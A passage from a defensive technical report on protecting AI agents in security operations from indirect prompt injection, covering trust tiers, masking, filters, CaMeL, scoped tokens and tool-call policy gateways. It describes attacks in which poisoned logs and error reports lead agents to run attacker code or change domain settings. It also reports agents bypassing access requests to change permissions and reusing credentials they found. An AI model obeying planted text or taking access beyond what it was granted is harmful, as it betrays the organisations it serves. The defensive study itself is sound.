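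Newer models are also vulnerable. In August 2026 the security start-up Tenet demonstrated an attack in which a company's firewall blocks a malicious request and logs its text word for word. When an analyst asks an agent to review the event, the agent, following instructions in the logged text, changes the company's domain settings to send traffic to the attacker. The attack worked nine times out of ten against the coding agent Claude Code, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* identifies the underlying model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never ran a planted command in LogJack.

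Tenet's method may explain much of the gap, though the tools and prompts also differed between the two tests, and Tenet sells protection against such attacks. In a laboratory test, Tenet had one AI agent develop an attack on another, using each refusal to find wording the target would accept, while Shah used the same texts for every model. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) describes an earlier experiment outside the laboratory, in which AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code.

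### Labelling data by source

A SOC can record who could have written each piece of data. The tiers below are one way to do this in the LT-204 case.

| Trust tier | Examples | How the agent may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the SOC or the company | The analyst's request, response procedures, the list of servers and their owners | As instructions or as facts |
| Recorded by a system the attacker does not control | The time and network address in a login record on an intact server, traffic counts from the firewall | As evidence |
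| Supplied by an outsider | The name typed in a failed login, the browser string, the body of the phishing email | As evidence of what somebody sent, never as an instruction |

The labels have to apply to individual fields, because a single login record contains data from two tiers. They also have to change during an incident. Once the attacker controls LT-204, the SOC should treat everything the laptop reports as supplied by an outsider. It should do the same for FS-1 if the attacker gains administrator rights there.

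Anything a model writes should get the lowest trust tier of any text it was based on. Tenet exploited the lack of this rule at Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Sentry's AI agent read a planted error report and presented the fake fix in it as its own finding. A coding agent that trusted Sentry's agent then ran the attacker's code.

A label that exists only as text in the prompt gives limited protection. Pandey and Bhujang put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. This cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on classification from 68% to 15%, but attacks that imitated the end of the log still corrupted 75% of summaries. Labels are more dependable when ordinary code acts on them before the model sees the data.

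Pasquini and colleagues built a defence of this kind, which they call AIOpsShield:

1. Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends a unique marker word to every input of the application and searches the telemetry for it. Any field that contains the word is one that outsiders can write to.
2. A language model drafts a template that picks out these fields in each type of record. The researchers recommend that a person check the templates.
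3. In operation, software replaces the contents of each such field with a neutral name such as "User#12". The same contents always get the same name, so the agent can still follow one user across several records.

The researchers repeated the earlier attacks with this defence in place, and none succeeded. They also report little effect on the agents' normal work. Human operators can still read the original logs. The defence fails if the setup misses a field or a record has no regular structure for a template to match.

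Masking is harder in security work. It relies on the finding that agents rarely need user-supplied text to repair an IT fault, but an agent investigating an intrusion often does need that text. It cannot judge whether an email is phishing if masking has replaced the email with "Email#7". A SOC could mask selectively, for example by showing user names that match an account in the company directory and masking all others. A stolen account's name would then stay visible, but an instruction typed into the user-name field would not reach the model.

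### Filtering out suspicious text

A filter scans incoming text for signs of injection before the model reads it. Shah ran commercial and open-source filters on the 32 planted texts. Microsoft's Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier each detected one, and Google's Model Armor detected none. Amazon's product did not inspect the results of tool calls. The filters detected the same texts without the surrounding log format, so the timestamps and error codes apparently made the instructions look routine.

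Pasquini and colleagues' tailored texts also got past Prompt Shields and two other detectors. Filters that do well against a fixed set of attacks generally do worse against an attacker who adapts to them. Shah cites a study in which adaptive attacks broke all eight defences tested.

A stricter filter can also block legitimate evidence, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to process its evidence. A filter is still useful for catching crude attempts. Its alerts are useful too, because an instruction to an AI model in a user-name field is good evidence of an attack. The filter should therefore flag the record for an analyst and keep the original as evidence.

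### Checking against a source the attacker cannot write to

An attacker can plant text saying that the IT department has already cleared LT-204. The SOC can easily test this by requiring a matching entry in its own ticket system, which the attacker cannot edit. It could also require a firewall record of unusual traffic from FS-1 before isolating that server.

Some of these checks need no second source. In the LevelBlue tests, the log still contained the attacker's real address, and only the summary was wrong. Ordinary code could compare every address and machine name in a summary with its source records and reject any that do not match.

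This would not catch a summary that omits the attack. To address this, Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the specific fields behind any verdict of "harmless", and letting it recommend inaction only when software can check the evidence. The cited fields must come from a trusted tier, or the model could cite the planted text.

The two sources also have to be independent. An alert and a login record that both copy the same user name count as one source, and so do two agents when one has read the other's report. Even independent and accurate records can mislead. An attacker with the employee's password could log in to a healthy server to make it look compromised. The server, the firewall and the directory would all record the login correctly, but isolating the server would still be false containment.

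### Separating the model that reads from the component that acts

In all the harmful tool calls above, the attacker's text reached a model that could choose the next action. Emerging Evaluations Project summarises a different design described by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. In this design, a quarantined model reads untrusted content and a more privileged model controls the tools.

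CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, turned this idea into a full design. In the LT-204 case it would work roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model sees the analyst's request and none of the logs. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The plan might be to list every server the employee's account has logged in to since yesterday and fetch the file-access records for each.
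2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a judgement about free text, such as whether an email asks for a password, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. That model has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call it checks whether the rules allow a value of that origin. For example, the isolation tool could accept a machine name from the company's inventory and refuse one from an email.

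A planted sentence can change an answer in step 3, but it cannot add a step to the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an analysis of CaMeL's use in companies, compares it with a sandbox that limits an agent's connections. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message, whereas CaMeL can block the message because of where the data came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because the language's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

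The design protects much less against false summaries. The text of the phishing email may still lead the quarantined model to report that the email is harmless, and if the plan closes the case on that answer, the attack succeeds without any forbidden tool call.

The design also prevents the agent from completing some tasks, because the planner must set out the investigation without access to the evidence. The plan above would find FS-1, because it covers every server the account used. It would not follow up a note on FS-1 that mentions a forgotten test system, unless the plan already included a step for such notes. Pasquini and colleagues doubt that defences based on fixed policies, in which they include CaMeL, transfer easily to work as open-ended as incident response. A SOC considering the design could test it by replaying closed incidents and counting how many investigations it still completes.

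A looser version would keep more of the agent's flexibility by letting one model investigate freely with read-only tools. The model then fills in a form with a containment action from a short list, a machine from the inventory and the numbers of the supporting records. A separate component, which never receives the free text, checks the form against policy and carries out the action with its own credentials.

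Restricting the agent to fixed options would stop an attacker from making it run an arbitrary command, but planted text could still lead the investigating model to name the wrong machine. When GPT-4o-mini could answer only from a fixed list, it accepted a false claim of authority for 33% of malicious records. The remaining risk is false containment, so the component that acts should check how critical the named machine is before isolating it.

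## Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

The component that isolates a machine has to log in to the endpoint tool, so it needs credentials, such as a password or a digital key. The quickest way to supply them is to let the agent use an analyst's login or a service account (an account for programs) that several scripts already share. Either option makes it hard to find out later who did what and usually gives the agent more access than it needs.

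Suppose the agent uses an analyst's login, and the endpoint tool's log records that she isolated FS-1. Nobody can tell from the log whether she or the agent did it. The agent can also reach everything she can, and if it misbehaves, disabling the login locks her out in the middle of an intrusion. If the agent instead shares a service account with the backup script and the vulnerability scanner, any of the three could have isolated FS-1. The account needs the combined permissions of all three, and changing its password interrupts all of them.

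NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents. An agent installed on an analyst's workstation may also run under the analyst's local account, which lets it use the analyst's identity without being given a password. NIST adds that agents can ask users for more information, which could include a password, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. MCP includes a warning against using the feature this way.

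### Acting for someone else

Authentication means establishing which person or program is making a request, and authorisation means deciding whether to allow it. Delegation means letting another party act on your behalf, preferably with only some of your permissions. When an agent uses an analyst's login, the endpoint tool authenticates and authorises the analyst, and has no record that she delegated anything.

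In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, technology chief of KloudStax, proposes that an agent doing a job for the business run under its own identity. When an agent does a task for one person, each request would carry both the agent's identity and the person's, and the agent could do only what both are allowed to do. In a SOC, an agent that sorts every incoming alert would run under its own identity alone, with mostly read access. An agent that isolates LT-204 at an analyst's request would carry both identities.

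This rule prevents the simplest form of the confused deputy problem, in which someone without access tricks a privileged program into using its access for them. For example, an employee who can't disable an account might have the agent do it. The same thing can happen without bad intent. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and, within seconds, tried to change the permissions directly.

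Checking the identities of both the agent and the analyst does not stop indirect prompt injection. If a planted log record leads the agent to target a healthy server, both identities are still genuine, and both may be allowed to isolate servers. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports NIST's view that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, rules kept separate from the agent and access decisions that do not depend on a model. A credential that works for only one operation on one machine is a practical way to apply least privilege.

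### One token for one laptop

A token is a piece of data that a program presents to show what it may do. In the LT-204 case, the agent could get and use one as follows:

1. When the agent starts, an identity service checks which program is running and on which computer. It then issues a certificate tied to a private key that the agent's software holds.
2. The analyst on duty signs in to the case system and asks the agent to isolate LT-204. The software around the model sends an authorisation server the agent's identity, the analyst's identity, the incident number, the operation and the target. It takes the analyst's name from her signed-in session, because a planted sentence could make the model supply the name of someone more powerful.
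3. The authorisation server checks that the agent and the analyst may both isolate laptops, and that the open incident includes LT-204. It issues a signed token that is valid for five minutes, permits this one isolation and works only with the endpoint tool.
4. The agent's software presents the token with a fresh signature from its private key. The endpoint tool checks both, isolates the laptop and records the agent, the analyst and the incident.
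5. The endpoint tool refuses to carry out a second operation with the same token, and after five minutes the token expires. LT-204 stays isolated. Releasing it requires a new token for a different operation.

A single-use token needs a rule for lost replies. If the laptop goes offline but the confirmation never reaches the agent, the agent will try again. Biometric Update describes a rule for access requests that would also work here. An identical retry from the same caller returns the original result without starting a second action.

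The model does not need access to the token. Thakker recommends a proxy, a separate program that checks the agent's identity, obtains a short-lived credential for the call and attaches it to the outgoing request. However, a proxy that attaches credentials to any request the agent makes is itself a confused deputy. If every agent shares one credential behind the proxy, the logs cannot show which agent made a request. Storing the secrets on the agent's own computer gives them little protection, even in a vault.

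He also warns about refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. An agent that holds both a five-minute access token and a long-lived refresh token effectively has a long-lived credential.

### What a thief gains

A stolen short-lived token is much less useful to an attacker than a permanent administrator key, particularly if the token works only with the agent's private key. Without this binding, it is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it.

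| | Token for LT-204, bound to the agent's key | Same token as a bearer token | Permanent administrator key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief can do | Nothing without the private key | Isolate LT-204, if the agent has not already used the token | Release LT-204, isolate FS-1, disable the analysts' accounts and create new ones |
| For how long | No usable time | Five minutes at most | Until somebody notices and cancels the key |
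| What the log shows | A refused request | The agent and the analyst, linked to one incident | The administrator account, with no incident or requester |

A thief who steals the bearer token can only do what the SOC was about to do, while one who steals the administrator key can create accounts that keep working after the SOC cancels the key. NIST notes that organisations often leave API keys (fixed passwords for programs) and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an intruder may well look for them.

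Expiry protects against stolen copies of a token but much less against someone who controls the agent's computer, because that person can use the private key to request new tokens. The damage then depends on which requests the authorisation server will grant. If it will issue the agent a token for any server at any time, the five-minute limit achieves very little.

NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents found working credentials and shared access information with each other, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. A SOC that issues narrow tokens should therefore also search the systems its agent can read for administrator keys.

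### Separate identities for investigating and changing systems

The component that reads untrusted text and the one that acts, which the previous section separated, also need separate keys. Otherwise, an attacker who steals the reading component's key could use it to isolate machines. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners suggests distinct roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator".

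Read permissions are harder to narrow than permissions to act, because a SOC can list its few containment actions in advance but cannot predict every record an investigation will need. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable. One compromise is to give the investigating agent a one-hour token for the relevant logs and require a new token for each change to a live system.

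Wide read access can also make an agent a confused deputy. A junior analyst may not be allowed to open personnel investigations, but an agent that can read them could reveal their contents in a summary. Booth and colleagues ask how organisations should judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user is authorised to see the result. Checking the analyst's permissions at each search would prevent the simplest leaks.

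The identity that changes systems needs its own limits. Vakulov (2026), in *Governing Non-Human Identities in Agentic Systems*, suggests that an agent might start isolating a machine but should not alter access policies or network rules. He warns that a compromised SOC agent could delete every reference to an attacker's address from the past day's logs. Neither of the two identities in the LT-204 case needs permission to delete logs.

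### The Five Eyes recommendations

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make several recommendations about agent identity:

- Each agent should have a distinct cryptographic identity with its own keys or certificates. Agents and services should authenticate each other on every call.
- Agents should use just-in-time credentials, issued when needed, for high-impact or privileged actions. They should also give fresh cryptographic proof of identity before each privileged call.
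- Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Delegation should have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.
- Agents should prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code.

The ban on agents changing their own privileges has to cover indirect routes. A response agent that can reset any password could reset an administrator's password, log in as the administrator and grant itself more access. The SOC can prevent this by letting the agent disable ordinary accounts but not reset passwords, and by giving it no permissions over administrators' accounts.

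Proving that an agent's code is unmodified helps protect against impostors and tampered programs, but not against indirect prompt injection, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction is still running the expected code.

### Sub-agents, the registry and revocation

An agent may create sub-agents for parts of its work. In the LT-204 case, the investigating agent might start one to read the file-access records on FS-1. If the sub-agent receives a copy of its parent's token, it can read everything the parent can, and reviewers cannot tell the two apart in the logs.

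A better arrangement gives the sub-agent its own identity and a narrower token. In a design from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, every delegation carries a signed record of who authorised whom, when and for what, and can only narrow permissions. The system that receives a request can check the whole chain without contacting a central registry. This helps when the network is unreliable, but a system that never contacts the registry will not detect that the SOC has just revoked the parent agent.

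When one agent issues a token to another, the new token must expire no later than the issuing agent's own. Otherwise, if three agents in a chain use five-minute tokens and each new token is issued just before the previous one expires, the last can remain valid until nearly 15 minutes after the first was issued. With this rule, all three expire within five minutes of the first being issued.

The Five Eyes guidance recommends a trusted registry of agents and their roles, which staff regularly compare with the agents that are running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry. The comparison can reveal an unregistered agent, or an entry that somebody forgot to remove when a trial ended. Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, calls such a leftover entry an orphaned identity. Kantara also warns of "identity drift", where an agent's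 capabilities change but its authorisation does not. Recording the model version in the registry would help with this.

If the response agent itself appears compromised, isolating its computer may not be enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop made this point, because an agent can reach many tools and connected services. The report on the workshop lists credential revocation among the areas that need more work. In the LT-204 case, the SOC would need to:

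1. stop the authorisation server from issuing tokens to the agent and its sub-agents;
2. cancel the agent's certificate and mark it as revoked in the registry;
3. end open sessions and cancel unused tokens at each tool;
4. look for actions already in a queue, which may still run after the tokens expire.

A tool that checks with a central service at every request can refuse the agent immediately, but one that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept an existing token until it expires. If the attacker has stolen the analyst's account instead, the SOC must also revoke every token that agents obtained on her behalf.

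### When the identity system itself is compromised

An attacker who controls the authorisation server can issue valid tokens for any agent. The signatures will be correct and the logs will show plausible names, so the checks described above no longer help. The response agent should then lose its ability to change systems until people have restored the identity service. This fits the Five Eyes advice that agents should stop and escalate in uncertain situations, but the guidance does not cover how responders should regain access.

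Human responders need emergency ("break-glass") accounts that do not depend on the compromised service. For the endpoint tool, this could be a local administrator account whose password and hardware key sit in a safe. Opening the safe could require two people, and any login could trigger an alert through a separate channel. After the incident, the SOC changes the credentials and reviews what people did with them. The agent should never have access to these accounts, because they bypass the controls that normally limit it.

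An outage of the authorisation server is more likely than a takeover and causes a similar problem. With five-minute tokens, an agent loses access within minutes of the server going offline, possibly halfway through containment. Longer-lived tokens would keep the agent working for longer, but would also give a thief more time to use a stolen token. A SOC can keep the short-lived tokens if its staff can finish containment by hand, which they should practise.

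### NIST and the standards in late 2026

NIST has published principles for agent identity but not yet a tested design. Its February concept paper proposed a demonstration project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, NIST's laboratory for practical security designs. Booth and colleagues listed agents that analyse security information and take or recommend action as a possible use, and noted that the sensitive data raises the risk. The paper drew more than 600 responses. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo says in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins this kind of work.

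On 15 September, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update, they call for accountable identities, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and records that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. The practice guide, with example designs and build details, is not yet out. The announcement of a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still describes the demonstration project as planned.

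Most of the components needed for the LT-204 token already exist. The gaps are mainly in chains of agents and in work that crosses several systems.

| Standard | What it does | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Issues access tokens; MCP uses the OAuth family to authorise agents | In use |
| SPIFFE | Gives programs cryptographic identities | In use |
| OAuth Token Exchange | Lets an agent act for a person, with both identities on record | Available |
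| Rich Authorization Requests | Limits a request to one action on one resource | Available |
| DPoP (Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession) | Binds a token to the sender's private key | Available |
| AuthZEN | Gives software a common way to ask a separate service for an access decision | Specification available |
| Transaction Tokens | Aims to carry authorisation through a chain of people and agents, narrowing it at each step | In development |
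| WIMSE | Extends program identities across several systems | Emerging |

Many proposals have no official standing. For instance, *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) is a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft expires in February 2027. A vendor that claims to follow such a draft is not following an IETF standard.

Neither NIST nor the Five Eyes agencies report a measured effect of separate identities or short-lived tokens. They argue from general security experience, including many past incidents with stolen long-lived credentials. That experience is a good reason to avoid permanent keys, but it does not show how much giving an agent its own identity reduces harm in a SOC. Vakulov cites unnamed reports that 90% of AI agents have broader permissions than they need, so the figure is weak evidence.

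A SOC can test whether its controls work by copying a token during an exercise and trying to use it from another computer, then again after it expires. It can also revoke the agent's access during a simulated incident and measure how long each tool keeps accepting the agent's requests.

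## Restricting the tools an agent can call

A SOC can tell the agent in its prompt never to isolate a server, but this only makes such a request less likely. If the isolation tool is built to reject requests to isolate servers, the request fails even if the model makes it.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, compared putting a policy in an agent's prompt with enforcing it in code. A simulated airline's customer-service agent had the airline's policy in its prompt, but 234 of the 353 calls it made to change something (66.3%) broke the policy. When the researchers converted the policy into rules that ordinary code enforced before each call, violations fell to 3 of 116 calls (2.6%). In a retail test, they fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The model was fairly small, and a more lenient reading of the clause on customer confirmation lowers the 66.3% to 36.8%.

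A prompt for a response agent in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) lists the available actions and adds "Do NOT invent new actions". If the software behind the model would run any action the model names, that instruction is the only protection against invented actions. A policy check, in which ordinary code outside the model decides whether a requested tool call may run, can reject any action that is not on the list.

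### Narrow tools instead of a command shell

A command shell runs any command it receives, with all the permissions of the account it runs under. An agent with a shell can isolate LT-204, but it can also delete logs or download a program. Code cannot reliably distinguish these actions by inspecting the command text, because the same command can be written in many ways or placed inside a script.

A narrow tool does one thing. For example, `isolate_host` could take the name of a machine, the numbers of the supporting log records and a duration in minutes. These parameters are typed, meaning each accepts only one kind of value, so code can look up the machine in the company's inventory and reject a duration of "forever". A separate tool releases the machine, and the SOC can withhold that tool from the agent.

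A narrow tool may still run shell commands. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the model can ask to block a network address but supplies only the address. Software checks that the value has the exact form of an address, then inserts it into a command template for Linux, Windows or macOS. Without that check, an attacker might add a second command to the address field.

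*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends treating the model as an untrusted planner and rejecting any call that does not parse. Software that guesses what a malformed call meant gives an attacker more ways to exploit it.

Choosing which tools an agent can call is only one part of least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also covers whether the current step needs the call, which arguments it may use, how much data the tool returns and how much access a sub-agent inherits. For instance, a search of FS-1's file-access records could return file names and times without the payroll data in the files.

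### Sorting tools by effect

A SOC can set a default rule for each tool according to what the tool does to the outside world.

| Effect | Examples | Possible default |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search the logs, list the files an account opened | Allow, with a cap on the amount of data returned |
| Reversible change | Isolate a laptop, disable an account, block a domain | Allow within limits, or require approval |
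| Message to others | Email an employee, notify a business partner | Fixed recipients and prepared text |
| Irreversible deletion | Wipe a disk, erase logs | Do not give the agent the tool |

Some tools are harder to classify than they look. Opening a link from the phishing email contacts the attacker's server and can send it data in the web address, even though it seems like reading. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) acknowledges that its own method would miss an attack that leaks data through tools classified as read-only. Restarting LT-204 erases the evidence in the laptop's memory, although it seems reversible. A message to the employee's stolen account may warn the attacker.

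The classification can also guide tool design. A tool that moves a phishing email to quarantine achieves most of what deletion does, but an analyst can restore the email if the agent was wrong.

*CyberLLM* (2026), a response system for vehicles, labels its tools by side effect and instructs the planning model to prefer those that only read or verify. Before each step, a separate guard written in ordinary code checks the action against the objective and the sources behind it. A second model also checks whether the action fits the objective, but it can only block actions that the code would allow. This is a sensible use of a second model because an attacker who manipulates it gains no new permissions.

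### Two requests for isolate_host

Suppose the SOC lets the agent isolate laptops without asking but requires approval for servers. A short policy in pseudo-code might be:

```
isolate_host(host, evidence, minutes)

at every call:
  refuse "invalid arguments"
      unless host is in the inventory
      and evidence is a list of record numbers
      and minutes is a whole number from 1 to 240
  refuse "outside this incident"
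      unless host is in the incident's target scope
  refuse "no supporting record"
      unless a cited record names host
      and comes from a different system
  refuse "needs approval"
      if host is a server and nobody has approved this call
  refuse "rate limit"
      if agents have isolated 3 hosts in the last 10 minutes
  otherwise allow

any tool without a policy: refuse
```

The agent first requests `isolate_host("LT-204", [4411], 120)`. The inventory lists LT-204 as a laptop, and the incident covers it. Record 4411 is a firewall entry showing the laptop's connection to the attacker's server. No agent has isolated anything in the past ten minutes. The gateway therefore allows the call.

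The agent then requests `isolate_host("FS-1", [4502], 120)`. Record 4502, from the company directory, shows the stolen account logging in to FS-1. The request satisfies the first three rules but fails the fourth, because FS-1 is a server and nobody has approved its isolation.

The evidence rule stops the agent from citing a record that does not exist or concerns another machine, but it does not check whether the record shows an attack. If the agent mistakes the nightly backup for data theft, the firewall's record of the transfer satisfies the rule because it is genuine and names FS-1. Only the approval rule then prevents false containment.

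The check runs in a gateway between the agent's software and the endpoint tool. It receives the tool name, the arguments, the incident number and the verified identities of the agent and the analyst. It fetches the cited records and looks up the machine type itself. It ignores the model's explanation, which planted text may have shaped. Yu and colleagues similarly use facts from actual tool results and users' messages, but never the model's own claims.

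The agent receives a refusal as an ordinary tool result, such as "FS-1 is a server and needs approval. Request approval or continue investigating." It can then read more logs while it waits for approval. The SOC should log each refusal, since repeated requests for a forbidden action may indicate prompt injection.

The policy needs to cover other actions that have the same effect as a restricted one. An agent that cannot isolate FS-1 might block the server's address at the firewall, which would cut off the same users. If the approval rule applies only to `isolate_host`, the agent can bypass it without malicious intent.

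Several commercial products already include such gateways. According to *guardscope* (2026), Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit makes a rule-based decision on every tool call, and existing policy languages for these checks include Rego, Cedar and CEL. A SOC can therefore use an existing language, but it still has to write the rules.

### Why the check runs at every call

An agent may work on an incident for hours. During that time an analyst can close the case, withdraw an approval or remove a machine from the target scope. If the software checks permissions only when the agent starts, these changes don't take effect until the agent restarts.

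The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example from customer support. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on the stored permission to run sensitive account functions. The agencies recommend that a central service verify identity and authorisation for each request.

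Rate limits also require checking every call, because whether a call is allowed depends on the number of recent actions. The limit should apply to the combined count across all the SOC's agents, or an agent could get around it by creating sub-agents.

### Rate limits, dry runs and expiry

A limit of three isolations in ten minutes stops an agent from disconnecting a whole office at once, but it still allows 432 a day, so a SOC would also want a daily limit. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* combines a cap on each batch of actions with a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again. An attacker could exploit a strict limit by provoking three harmless isolations before moving to a fourth machine. When the agent reaches the limit, the gateway should refuse the call and alert an analyst.

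A dry run reports what a call would do without carrying it out. For LT-204 it might list one user and no dependent services, while for FS-1 it might list 140 open connections and tonight's payroll run. *AgentSOC* (2026) starts its response actions in dry-run mode and enables full execution only when conditions in the environment meet its requirements. A dry run shows what an action would disrupt but not whether the agent has chosen the right machine. The policy check has to run again before the real call, because the situation may have changed since the dry run.

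Automatic expiry lifts an isolation or a network block after a set time unless somebody renews it. With a two-hour limit, a healthy laptop that the agent isolates at 3 a.m. is back on the network by 5 a.m., even if nobody notices the mistake. The timer has to run in the endpoint tool or another service, because an agent that has crashed cannot lift its own blocks. The agent also should not be able to renew a block indefinitely.

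Letting the isolation expire is riskier when the laptop is infected, because the malware regains its connection. The SOC can alert an analyst well before the deadline and keep confirmed cases isolated until somebody has cleaned the machine.

### PocketAgents

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested a typed boundary on agents that stopped a simulated attack in progress. Each agent consists of three data files. The manifest lists the permitted actions, required report fields and search limits. A prompt describes how to investigate, and a context file describes the local network, including trusted subnets and expected services. A reviewer can see what an agent may do without reading its program code.

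An investigation runs as follows:

1. A sensor raises an alert, and the software selects the agent whose manifest covers that type of alert.
2. The agent searches the telemetry through a read-only interface. The manifest limits the number of searches and the number of records each returns.
3. The agent ends with a structured report that states whether it confirms an attack and, if so, what to block.
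4. Ordinary code checks that the report parses, contains the required fields and requests an action from the manifest.
5. If the report passes and confirms an attack, a separate component applies the block.

The design also includes a check that the target appears in the telemetry the agent retrieved. In the tested version, the researchers did this check only after each run, so it could not have prevented a wrong block.

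The tests took place in Perry, a testbed that emulates a small company network. The attack, modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group, scanned the network, spread between machines, connected to a control server and stole files. One agent looked for the connection to the control server and the other looked for the theft. The only action either agent could request was a network block.

Of 36 planned runs, 18 never reached an agent because the model providers rejected the requests. The other 18 produced these results:

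| Model | Attack blocked | Report rejected | No attack confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 1 |

In the 13 successful runs, the block came 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt, and the attacker infected only one machine and stole nothing. In each of the other five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

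All four rejected reports came from the agent looking for theft. GPT-4o-mini wrote an analysis but never produced the required report. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight structured reports as it worked but left the report out of its final answer. The researchers did not accept earlier reports because the agent might have revised its conclusions since. That is reasonable, but every rejection helps the attacker. A SOC could return the error to the model for one more attempt and alert an analyst if that also fails.

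Precise tool parameters can keep an agent from blocking legitimate traffic. In one successful run, an infected web server had two connections to the same address, one carrying normal monitoring data and the other leading to the attacker's control software on a different port. The agent specified both the address and the port, so the monitoring connection stayed up, whereas a tool that accepted only an address would have cut both connections.

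All 13 blocks hit the attacker's control server. GPT-5.2 made no wrong block in these six runs, a far better record than in OpenSec. The boundary may not account for the whole difference, because each PocketAgents agent had only one action and a narrow question to answer, and Barbieri and colleagues did not run the same models without the boundary. Every trial contained an attack, so the trials did not measure a rate of false containment. They also excluded deliberate prompt injection, and the prototype cannot set blocks to expire.

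### Progent

A PocketAgents manifest stays the same from one incident to the next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed an early policy language for permissions that change with the task. A rule allows or forbids a tool call when its arguments meet certain conditions, for example "allow `isolate_host` when host is LT-204". Forbid rules take precedence over allow rules, and a call that matches no rule is blocked.

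A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any untrusted data. It may propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P permits. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it permits nothing the old policy refused. Otherwise it is an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, decides which of the two applies. Narrowings take effect automatically, while expansions need approval.

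In the LT-204 case, the first policy might permit searches for the stolen account and isolation of the laptop. When a log reveals the login to FS-1, the model proposes an expansion of the policy to include the server's file-access records. A planted instruction to isolate a healthy backup server would also produce an expansion. The solver classifies both simply as expansions, so someone still has to distinguish the useful request from the malicious one.

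Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, chat and banking tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Yu and colleagues report that the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

The first policy provided most of the protection, reducing attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates. The 1.0% result came from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

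Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, but the AgentDojo setup already allowed the common read-only tools. A SOC that restricts reading as well would probably see more expansions, and so more work for reviewers, because an investigation keeps leading to new systems.

Progent's default refusal message tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. In incident response this could encourage the agent to look for another way to take FS-1 offline, so the SOC should replace the message with one that directs the agent to the approval process.

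### Progent's successors

Among the successors tested directly against Progent, *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest results across several models and types of task. It reduces each proposed call to a fixed set of facts, such as whether the task permits the tool and whether an argument came from untrusted text. Code reads some of these facts directly from the system, and a language model supplies the others by choosing from a preset list of answers. Fixed rules then determine whether the call may run.

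GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds with human review, and a solver checked them for conflicts and gaps before use. The table gives the results with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent's model. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, often requires the agent to find its legitimate targets in outside data.

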